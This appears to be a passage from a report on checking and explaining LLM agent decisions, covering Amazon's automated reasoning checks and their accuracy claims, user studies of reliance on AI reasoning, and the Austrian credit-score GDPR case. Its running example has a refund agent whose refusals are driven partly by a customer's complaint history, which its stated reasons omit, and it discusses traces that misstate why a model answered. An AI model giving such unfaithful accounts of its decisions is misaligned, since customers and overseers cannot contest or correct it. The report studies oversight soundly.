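There are seven possible results. In the table, M stands for the policy's rules, P for the premises and C for the claim, and ⊨ means "implies".

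| Result | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | M and P ⊨ C | A refusal on day 50 |
| INVALID | M and P ⊨ not C | A refusal on day 20 |
| SATISFIABLE | M and P imply neither C nor its opposite | A refusal on day 34 |
| IMPOSSIBLE | M ⊨ not P: the premises contradict the rules or each other, or the rules conflict | An answer that gives the order's age as both 20 and 50 days |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translations agree too little to meet the threshold | "You've missed the return window", which could mean day 30 or day 45 |
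| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text doesn't fit the policy's variables | "We close at six on Sundays" |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the logic exceeds the processing limits | A very long letter with hundreds of claims |

The software checks for IMPOSSIBLE before VALID because contradictory premises imply every claim. Otherwise, an answer that gave two different ages for the same order could count as proof both that a refund is due and that it should be refused.

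When an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst of the individual results. The order from worst to best is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE and VALID. For a VALID or INVALID claim, the product also returns the rules that led to the result. According to An and colleagues, this is enough for a third party to repeat the proof with other software, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on Amazon's own check.

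### Day 20, day 34 and day 50

The shop's two rules give these results for either decision:

| Day | The agent refuses | The agent grants a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | INVALID | VALID |
| 34 | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |
| 50 | VALID | INVALID |

For a refusal on day 20, the product returns the first rule as the one the agent broke. For a refusal on day 50, it returns the second rule as proof.

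A SATISFIABLE result comes with two scenarios, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. Comparing them usually reveals a missing condition. In an example from An and colleagues, employees can take parental leave if they have worked for a year and submitted a form, but a chatbot's answer mentions only the year of work. The employee would have submitted the form in one scenario but not in the other, so the company would know to add the form requirement.

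On day 34, no condition is missing. The order is 34 days old in both scenarios, but the shop refuses a refund in one and grants it in the other. The policy has no variable for complaints, so the solver never receives them. The product would therefore have returned the same result for all forty of the engineer's reruns, even though removing the complaint history cut the refusals from 17 to 3.

The shop could get a better result by encoding what it is allowed to do instead of what it does. "We are allowed to refuse" would then be VALID on day 34, and the manager would have proof that the refusal complied with the policy. But "we are allowed to grant a refund" would also be VALID, so the proof would justify the refusal but not explain why the shop refused instead of granting a refund.

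AWS acknowledges in *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks* that automated reasoning isn't suitable for subjective decisions that need human judgement. Vague rules such as "respond as soon as possible", an example from *interwhen* (2026), are also a problem.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in its launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the claim in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Neither announcement gives the data behind the figure, but An and colleagues do.

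The test used ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. It included 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker shouldn't approve, mostly made by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the conclusion. The product checked all 563 answers three times against rules that nobody had reviewed, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

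| | Result was VALID | Any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was correct | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not correct | 10 | 548 |

The figure closest to the advertised one is what the paper calls soundness, defined as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals. This is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The same table gives much lower figures for other measures:

- **Precision**, the share of VALID results that were right, was 169/179, or 94.4%.
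- **Recall**, the share of correct answers that the product approved, was 169/1,131, or 14.9%.
- **Accuracy** in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 717/1,689, or 42.4%.

A checker that rejected every answer would have a soundness of 100%, while one that approved every answer would be right 67% of the time, because about two-thirds of the answers were correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score higher on their measure by withholding approval, so they also report recall. The announcements don't mention recall, and their phrase "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a poor description of the product because it detected only 15% of the correct responses.

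*Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS article for start-ups (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), describes the result differently, stating that more than 99% of the answers flagged as VALID on this dataset were correct. That would be the precision, which the paper puts at 94.4%. An earlier version of the paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), put it at 92.6%.

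An and colleagues make a reasonable case for soundness as a measure, explaining that their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one of them is to end in a wrong approval. Precision would also be higher with a more accurate chatbot, because there would be fewer wrong answers to approve. The product approved 14.9% of the correct answers and 1.8% of the incorrect ones. If those rates held for a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, about 99.4% of its VALID answers would be correct, though 95% of its answers would be correct without any check.

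The test also has weaknesses that affect every measure. An and colleagues note that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make. Because the product checked each answer three times, the ten wrong approvals could have come from as few as four answers.

The low recall also affects the cost. Buliani and colleagues estimate that checking 100,000 interactions a month would cost $13.60, compared with $80,000, or 80 cents each, for human review. But 89% of answers in the test didn't pass, and sending that share to human reviewers would cost about $71,500. A company would probably have a model rewrite most of the failed answers first, which is cheaper but takes time.

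### A proof or a second opinion

AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* argues that having another language model judge the answer, the obvious alternative to these checks, can't give a formal, auditable guarantee because both models are probabilistic.

An and colleagues support this with an example about a park. Admission is $50, reduced by 25% in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 fee for using the discount. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of admission and come in multiples of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for admission in the low season, and a chatbot answers that it isn't.

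Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 judged the answer correct. Without credits, the visit costs $35.75, which is 35 cents too much. Opus dismissed credits because they reduce the discount. The solver found that the visitor could buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the other $23.13 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The result was SATISFIABLE because the chatbot's answer holds only if the visitor doesn't buy credits.

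A solver considers every combination that the rules allow, whereas the models in this example followed one line of reasoning and stopped. Newer models might well solve this example, but a company would have no guarantee that they had considered every case.

But the proof also depends on how somebody encoded the tax, because the solver can't determine what "the final expense" means. The AWS team applied the tax to the $32.13 the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the admission price of $38.13 instead, the visit would cost $35.94 with credits, and the chatbot would be right.

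The wider comparison with language-model judges is less one-sided than the example. The judges in this table used either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a group of three model calls.

| Method | Wrong approvals | Correct approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's product, three translations that all agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's product, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
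| Three model judgements that all agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

The product made a third as many wrong approvals as the three judgements, which matters if each wrong approval has serious consequences. But its precision was only two points higher, and the single judge with extended reasoning approved more than three times as many correct answers as the product. With only one translation, the product did about as well as the three judgements, so much of its advantage seems to come from requiring the translations to agree.

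The better argument for a proof is that people can dispute it. The result lists the premises, the claim and the rules, so a customer or auditor can point to whichever is wrong. A model judge also writes an explanation, but that explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict. Opus's explanation of the park prices was fluent and mostly correct.

### Errors the solver can't detect

The solver's result is guaranteed to be correct only if the rules and the translation are correct. Mistakes can enter in several places before the solver runs.

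The first is the rules themselves. In one AWS walkthrough, an insurer's manual lists many kinds of unacceptable driver, including drivers with more than two major violations and new customers with three or more accidents. One rule the software extracted makes a driver acceptable "if and only if" they have no more than two violations. Taken literally, this rule would accept a new customer with four accidents and an otherwise clean record. AWS warns on the same page that rule extraction is probabilistic and strongly recommends editing the rules.

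An and colleagues tested how much human review helps with a refund policy from the airline Ryanair. The policy excludes refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but lists exceptions elsewhere. The software didn't link the exceptions to the general rule and produced two conflicting rules. If the airline had refused to let a passenger board, one rule required a refund and the other prohibited it, so the software labelled a correct answer IMPOSSIBLE.

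| Ryanair policy, 62 tests | Correct answers approved (of 44) | Wrong answers approved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Before human review | 11 | 2 |
| After human review | 20 | 0 |

The review took several hours of human work. Only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers, so some of the improvement may have come from fitting the rules to the tests. Even after the review, the product approved fewer than half of the correct answers.

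Some problems in the policy had no technical solution. For instance, it was unclear whether a passenger who took a flight that left five hours late could still claim a refund. Bayless and colleagues write that only people with authority can decide what such a passage means. Large policies are harder to review. The software extracted 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from one 274-page document.

Translation can also introduce errors. Requiring three models to agree catches mistakes that only one makes, but all three can misread a sentence in the same way. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, studied a related problem, translating security requirements into logic. For example, "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" could mean that any valid password or certificate is enough, or that each request needs both a certificate and a signed token. Choosing the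 translation most candidates agreed on was unsafe in 25% of the 20 cases that experts judged.

The paper's own method orders the candidate translations from strictest to loosest and has a model judge each difference separately. It chose safely in all 20 cases. On 152 further requirements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they checked only the cases that another model had flagged. The sample is small and the requirements are more technical than a refund message, so the 25% isn't an estimate for Amazon's product, which requires unanimous agreement by default. It does show that agreement between models is weak evidence of a correct translation.

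Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose another test in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to compare the two logical versions. If the versions differ, at least one translation step went wrong. A match is good evidence that the translation is faithful, although a model could make the same mistake twice.

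A third problem is that the result covers only the parts of an answer that fit the policy's variables. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the check may return VALID. Similarly, the shop's agent could write, "You bought this 50 days ago and you complain too much, so we won't refund it." The check would return VALID for the refusal and, at most, list the remark about complaints as untranslated text, although that remark is what the shop most needs to know about.

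Finally, the check takes its premises from the text, not from the shop's records. Suppose the agent misreads an order date, tells a customer on day 20 that the order is 50 days old, and refuses a refund. The refusal follows from that premise, so the result is VALID, even though the shop owes the customer a refund. To prevent this, code could look up the order's real age and add it to the text before the check. The two ages would then contradict each other, so the result should be IMPOSSIBLE.

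### Rules that check and rules that decide

The product tests an answer that the agent has already written, so the rules cited by the check may justify the answer without having helped produce it. The shop can show this by changing the 45 in the second rule to 60 and repeating the refusal on day 50. If only the checker's copy of the rule changes, the agent will probably still refuse, but the check's result will change from VALID to SATISFIABLE.

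If code applied the two rules itself and passed the remaining requests to staff, the day-50 request would go to staff after the same change instead of being refused. In that system, the 45-day rule would both cause and justify the refusal.

A rule in the checker can still help cause an answer if the company acts on the results. The product never blocks an answer. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the company's own software decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask for more information. If the agent refuses a refund on day 20, the software can send the broken rule back to the model, which will probably write a new answer granting the refund. Without the check, the customer would have received a refusal, so the rule helped cause the final answer.

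An and colleagues tried this kind of rewriting on policies from six businesses. After three rounds, the share of VALID answers rose from 9% to 46%. The same product checked the rewritten answers, so the increase doesn't show how many were correct. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average, although AWS tells start-ups that the rewriting happens "in milliseconds behind the scenes".

The start-up guide also advises companies to log every round. An auditor needs those records because the final answer looks the same whether the agent was right the first time or changed its decision after a failed check. Rewriting can't help on day 34, because no answer that keeps both the decision and the order's age can be VALID. The shop should send those requests to staff instead of letting the software retry.

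AWS gives two reasons for not letting code decide everything. Hard-coded rules become difficult to maintain, and they need highly structured inputs. Both are good reasons for an insurer with a long manual and customers who describe their situations in their own words. They are much weaker for the shop, which has two rules and already has every order date in a database.

AWS also sells a tool that controls an agent's actions instead of checking its answers. As Buliani and colleagues explain, the company using the agent writes permissions in a language called Cedar, and a gateway outside the agent applies them before any tool runs. The gateway blocks every action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any that permit it. The shop could forbid refunds after day 45. If the agent then tried to issue one on day 50, the gateway would block it because of that rule.

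But if the agent had refused on day 50 without trying to issue a refund, the gateway would never have checked the Cedar rule, and the log of blocked actions would be empty. The gateway also can't enforce the first half of the shop's policy, because it can permit a refund on day 20 but can't make the agent issue one. To guarantee that customer a refund, the shop needs code that issues it.

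## User studies: what reviewers do with reasoning and sources

Automated checks leave many cases for people to review, including answers that Amazon's product doesn't approve and refund requests like the one on day 34. Companies expect these reviewers to read the agent's reasoning, open its citations and notice anything wrong. Several recent experiments have measured how well people do this.

Most of them measure reliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer. Suppose a manager at the shop reviews 100 of the agent's answers.

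| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 76 | 4 |
| 20 wrong answers | 12 | 8 |

Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, which the manager did in 84 cases. The manager also accepted 12 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 60%. Suppose the agent then adds a persuasive explanation to every answer, and the manager accepts 79 of the right answers and 17 of the wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 88 answers to 96, but good decisions fall from 84 to 82. A company that tracks only how often its staff agree with the agent would mistake this for an improvement.

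### Explanations and sources for hard questions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an August 2024 experiment in which 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers and came with a response from an invented AI system called Theta. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four, but participants didn't know this. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three sources, or with both an explanation and sources. Participants could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

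ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers. The sources were real and mostly accurate. The last column is the average of participants' accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
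| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. (People agreed with unexplained wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

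People were most accurate with sources alone, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people accepted its answers at the same rates, they would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and participants opened one in only 26% of the cases where sources were available. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't.

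Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. These three answers may have been easier to doubt anyway, but it makes sense that a visible mistake would make some people less likely to agree.

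Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a justification for an answer, but users often take it to describe what caused the answer. In an earlier study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine took its explanations as at least partly describing how it had reached its answers. One of them thought a citation implied that the information came from the cited source. The planted-text experiments give good reason to doubt that.

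### Reading the reasoning

A reasoning trace gives a reviewer more to check than a short explanation does. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, with one of five displays, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

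| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The full trace helped people accept right answers but not reject wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. But only 25 people saw each display, and they judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

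Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. A different model, which had no part in producing the answers, had written the arguments afterwards, so they were plausible but not faithful.

People catch some kinds of bad reasoning more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI model's reasoning about a moral scenario and asked whether it contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69% of the traces with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that skipped an important premise. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the traces that had none. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system.

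This is worrying for the shop, because its trace misleads only by omission. The participants also had the scenario's picture and text in front of them, so they could have found the missing premise. The shop's manager could read the complaint history in the file but could not know that it belonged in the reasoning.

A right answer doesn't show that the reasoning is sound either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on machine-checkable maths problems and found that 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning.

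### Judged importance and actual importance

A reviewer who has to explain a decision will probably look for the line in the trace that settled it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether that line can be identified from the text. Their judges were language models with up to 32 billion parameters, not people.

The researchers measured a step's actual importance by stopping a trace just before the step and letting the model continue 50 times, then doing the same just after it. The step's importance is the change in how often the model reached its original final answer. In one trace about a geometry problem, two sentences look equally important to a reader. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which had no effect. In the second, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of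 point A, which raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be confident it changed this chance by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps in their main test qualified, or about six in a trace of 300.

The judges were poor at finding the consequential steps. The best untrained judge reached only about a ninth of the attainable score on one set of problems and a sixth on another. The attainable score is below full marks because 50 reruns give only an estimate of each step's importance. Training helped mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. On the first set of problems, 55% to 60% of the steps that trained judges ranked highest in those traces were consequential, close to the attainable 62%. In traces that ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% of the top-ranked steps were consequential,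 against an attainable 72%.

The study used maths problems and small models, and people might do better than the judges. The measure also differs from what a reviewer may mean by "important", because a step the model would have written anyway scores zero, even if the argument needs it. In the refund case, counting the days since purchase would probably score zero.

In another test, closer to the refund case, Du and colleagues asked a small model whether people in 100 everyday disputes had behaved badly, with and without a cue suggesting the answer. At least one step was consequential in 58% of traces without the cue and 15% of traces with it. The cue had mostly fixed the answer before the reasoning began, so even a trace that mentions the cue may have had little effect on the answer.

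### Professionals checking an agent's work

Professionals know more than the participants in most of these experiments. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer and citations of an agent that searches medical literature, rated whether each source supported the agent's answer, and could change their own.

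The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the agent's answers. They corrected 110 of their own errors and abandoned 23 right answers. But the paper's counts imply that the agent was right in 87.5% of the cases, so the physicians would have done better by accepting all its answers. In the 92 cases where the agent was wrong, the physicians gave the right final answer in 31, or about a third. In all 31, they had been right before they saw the agent's answer.

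The citations seemed to make a large difference in both directions.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the agent | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, agent right: adopted the agent's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, agent wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The numbers in the second row are small. The physicians also rated the sources themselves, and someone already persuaded by an answer may judge its sources leniently. Still, a source that appears to support a wrong answer is dangerous, and legal research tools often produce such sources.

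The study can't show how often physicians would open sources unprompted, because they had to rate every one. The best figures on voluntary checking come from other groups. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They clicked on about 12% of references in ChatGPT, the highest rate of any system, and were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway.

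Companies can require staff to open sources. At the University of Illinois Chicago, two employees reviewed evidence that an agent had compiled about medical researchers' achievements, and they had to open the source of every finding before accepting, editing or rejecting it. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues, 2026) reports that both employees kept 81.7% of 507 findings, and that poor sourcing was the main reason for rejection. Each took a median of 14 minutes per researcher, or roughly 19 seconds per finding. That is enough time to check a simple claim against a web page, but not to read a court opinion.

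The two reviewers rejected 93 findings between them, but they both rejected only 31 of these. If the university had employed only one of them, either 20 or 42 of the 93 would have gone into the record, depending on which reviewer it was. Arvan and colleagues planted no errors, so nobody knows how many mistakes both reviewers missed.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in a research paper written by an agent and gave reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers with only the paper and its code reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. Four others, who could also question a second agent with access to the full record of the research, reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched. The groups were tiny and the researchers were testing their own tool, but the difference is large. It suggests that giving reviewers a mass of raw material isn't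 enough if they can't search it in the time they have.

### What to show a reviewer

The best argument for showing an agent's reasoning is that it lets people dispute errors. If an agent refuses a request because it has the wrong order date, the customer can correct the date when the reasoning is shown, but not when they see only the refusal. In the experiments, people also noticed many contradictions and invented details when they could see the reasoning.

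Fluent reasoning makes people more likely to accept wrong answers and may discourage them from asking questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. An explanation meant to help customers contest a refusal could therefore lead more of them to accept the refusal.

On balance, the evidence favours showing sources with the answer and keeping the full trace for reviewers who can search it. There is little support for adding a paragraph that argues only for the agent's decision. Presenting arguments for and against the decision is worth trying, as is software that highlights contradictions. The students hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, so showing the relevant passage beside each claim might get more people to check it. None of these studies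 tested that.

These results won't fully carry over to daily work. Theta and DeepSeek-R1 were wrong half the time, whereas an employee may see dozens of good answers before a bad one and stop checking closely. But employees usually know their subject and may be held responsible for the result. Being observed also affects behavior. Participants opened sources in 64% of cases in the think-aloud study, where a researcher was on the call, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

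Checking still needs to be thorough when the reviewer is an AI. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs against companies' accounts and caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up only one line.

The shop can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing 20 decisions it knows to be wrong into a month's work, with a safeguard that stops any of them from reaching a customer. The planted mistakes could include a wrong order date or a clause from an old policy. If staff catch 8, their true catch rate is probably between about 20% and 64%, a wide range but much better than assuming they catch everything. The test wouldn't show whether staff notice that complaints caused a refusal, because the records may give no sign of it.

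## A refused phone contract in Austria: what the law asks of an explanation

The shop can decide how carefully its staff review the agent's decisions, but the law sometimes determines what a company must tell the person affected. The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had rated her a poor risk.

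### How the case reached the EU's highest court

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. D&B had already told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to add nothing more. In October 2019 a federal court found that D&B's explanation didn't let CK understand how it had arrived at her score.

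D&B still told CK nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the order, decided that D&B had done enough. CK challenged that decision, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to tell her. The expert said this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of the scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers.

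CK had good reason to want a check. The phone company had refused her because of an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month, yet the score D&B disclosed to her indicated very good credit. The Vienna court reasoned that if nobody could verify such information, companies could supply false accounts and the right would be worthless. It asked the EU's highest court what counts as "meaningful" information, whether the information must be full enough to show that the decision was really based on it, and what happens when a company claims a trade secret.

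### What D&B has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had "a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court reasoned that this right exists to help people contest significant decisions that a system makes without human involvement, as the GDPR allows, and that they can't do so properly without understanding the reasons. The explanation must therefore make clear which of their personal data the system used. A company must provide it even if the system is complicated.

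The Court also ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. D&B could therefore hand over the formula on the expert's list and still fail to explain the score. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find a simpler explanation sufficient, one that tells CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual test an engineer would run on the shop's agent.

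The Court said that if D&B had never given CK the profile behind the refusal, she could obtain it through her ordinary right to see her own data. D&B also had to explain how it had reached that result and why it differed from the "equal weighting" score. But the Court did not expressly require D&B to give CK enough information to verify the explanation herself.

A company that claims a trade secret must disclose the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow this, because the authority or court must weigh each case individually.

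Law firms have summarised the ruling differently. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) tells companies they must provide detailed information on "the data and formulas". A&O Shearman's summary in Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* concludes that handing over a formula or algorithm doesn't comply. A&O Shearman's reading is closer to the judgment, at least on what the customer receives. A company should still keep the formula, because a court ruling on a trade secret may need to see it.

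Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit-information firms to draw its attention to the judgment.

### If an LLM agent had refused the contract

The case concerned a credit score, not a language model, so what follows is analysis that a court might disagree with. The right covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court assumed that CK's refusal was such a decision and didn't examine how serious it is to lose a €10 contract. A refused refund for a kettle may well fall outside the right.

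Suppose the phone company uses an LLM agent. The company's policy forbids contracts for anyone with unpaid debts above €500 and leaves every other application to the agent's judgement. An applicant has no unpaid debts but paid one electricity bill late. The agent refuses the contract and writes that the late payment was the reason.

The action log would show that the agent retrieved the applicant's income, address, date of birth and payment history, but not which of these it relied on. The log would therefore only partly meet the requirement to identify the data used. Sending the applicant the whole log would also give them the sort of step-by-step description that the Court rejected.

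A reasoning summary is short and in plain language, so it seems much closer to what the Court requires. But an explanation must also be faithful to what was "actually applied", and a summary can omit whatever changed the decision. D&B's "equal weighting" account was also short and understandable, but the score that came with it contradicted the refusal. A raw reasoning trace can also omit what changed the decision, and would probably be too long to count as concise.

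The agent might cite the clause that leaves such applications to its judgement. The citation would prove that the clause exists and applies to this applicant, but the same clause would support an acceptance. A rule check could similarly prove that the company was allowed to refuse, without showing which principle the agent followed in refusing this applicant.

A company can give the explanation the law asks for much more easily when code makes the decision. If an applicant owes €800, the company can explain that it refuses anyone with unpaid debts above €500, and that it would have considered the application if the debts had been €500 or less. The applicant then knows which data and principle the company used, and what would have changed the result.

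For decisions left to the agent, the company would have to test what affected the outcome. In this invented example, it runs the application 20 times unchanged and 20 times with each of three changes.

| Change to the applicant's file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Late payment removed | 15 |
| Income raised from €1,900 to €2,500 a month | 17 |
| Address moved to another district | 4 |

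The drop from 18 to 15 could easily be chance, unlike the drop from 18 to 4. The company's letter should therefore explain that an AI system decided the application, that the address counted most, and that the system would probably have accepted the application with an address in another district. The company may not want to send that letter, but it gives the applicant something to contest, whereas the letter about the late payment would have led the applicant to contest the wrong factor.

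The agent accepted 2 of the 20 unchanged applications, so an identical applicant might have got the contract by luck. A court would still face this difficulty, which the Austrian case didn't raise. Chance is arguably part of the procedure actually applied, and if so, the company would have to disclose it.

Time is another problem. The Court ruled more than five years after the federal court first found D&B's explanation inadequate. If a company rents its model, the provider could well retire it long before a case like this ends, and tests on a newer model wouldn't show what the old one had relied on. It would be safer to run the tests as soon as somebody objects and keep the results.

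The rules on trade secrets are also harder to apply when a company rents its model. The company can show a judge its own prompts, policies and test results in confidence. But if the provider returns only a summary and encrypted reasoning, the company has no readable trace to disclose, whatever the judge decides about secrecy.

### Records, reasons and true reasons

People often confuse three duties: keeping records, giving reasons and giving the true reasons. The phone company meets the first by storing a complete log of the refusal. To meet the second, it must tell the applicant a reason, such as a late payment. The third is stricter, because a letter citing the late payment would breach it if the real reason was the applicant's address.

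The table applies this distinction to the main EU and US rules, as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | True reasons, for the person affected | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Records | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Information for the company using the system | From 2 December 2027 for the same uses |
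| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons, for the person affected | Not postponed by name, but its present effect is unclear |
| US Regulation B | True reasons, for the credit applicant | In force |
| US guidance on banks' models | Nothing enforceable | Current, but excludes generative AI |

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret their output. Neither article entitles the applicant to an explanation. A system could comply with both and still leave the company using it unable to work out why it refused a particular applicant.

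The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that credit assessment is among the postponed uses. For high-risk AI covered by the EU's product-safety laws, the articles apply from 2 August 2028.

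The Act's own right to an explanation is in *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It covers decisions that a company takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when an employee makes the final decision. The person affected can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the Court's ruling, the article doesn't explicitly require these to be the elements that actually produced the decision. Neither does the GDPR's phrase "the logic involved", but the Court interpreted it as requiring this and could interpret Article 86 the same way.

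It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amending regulation doesn't include it among the postponed provisions. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says that the general date is unchanged and only particular obligations have moved, so on that reading the right already exists.

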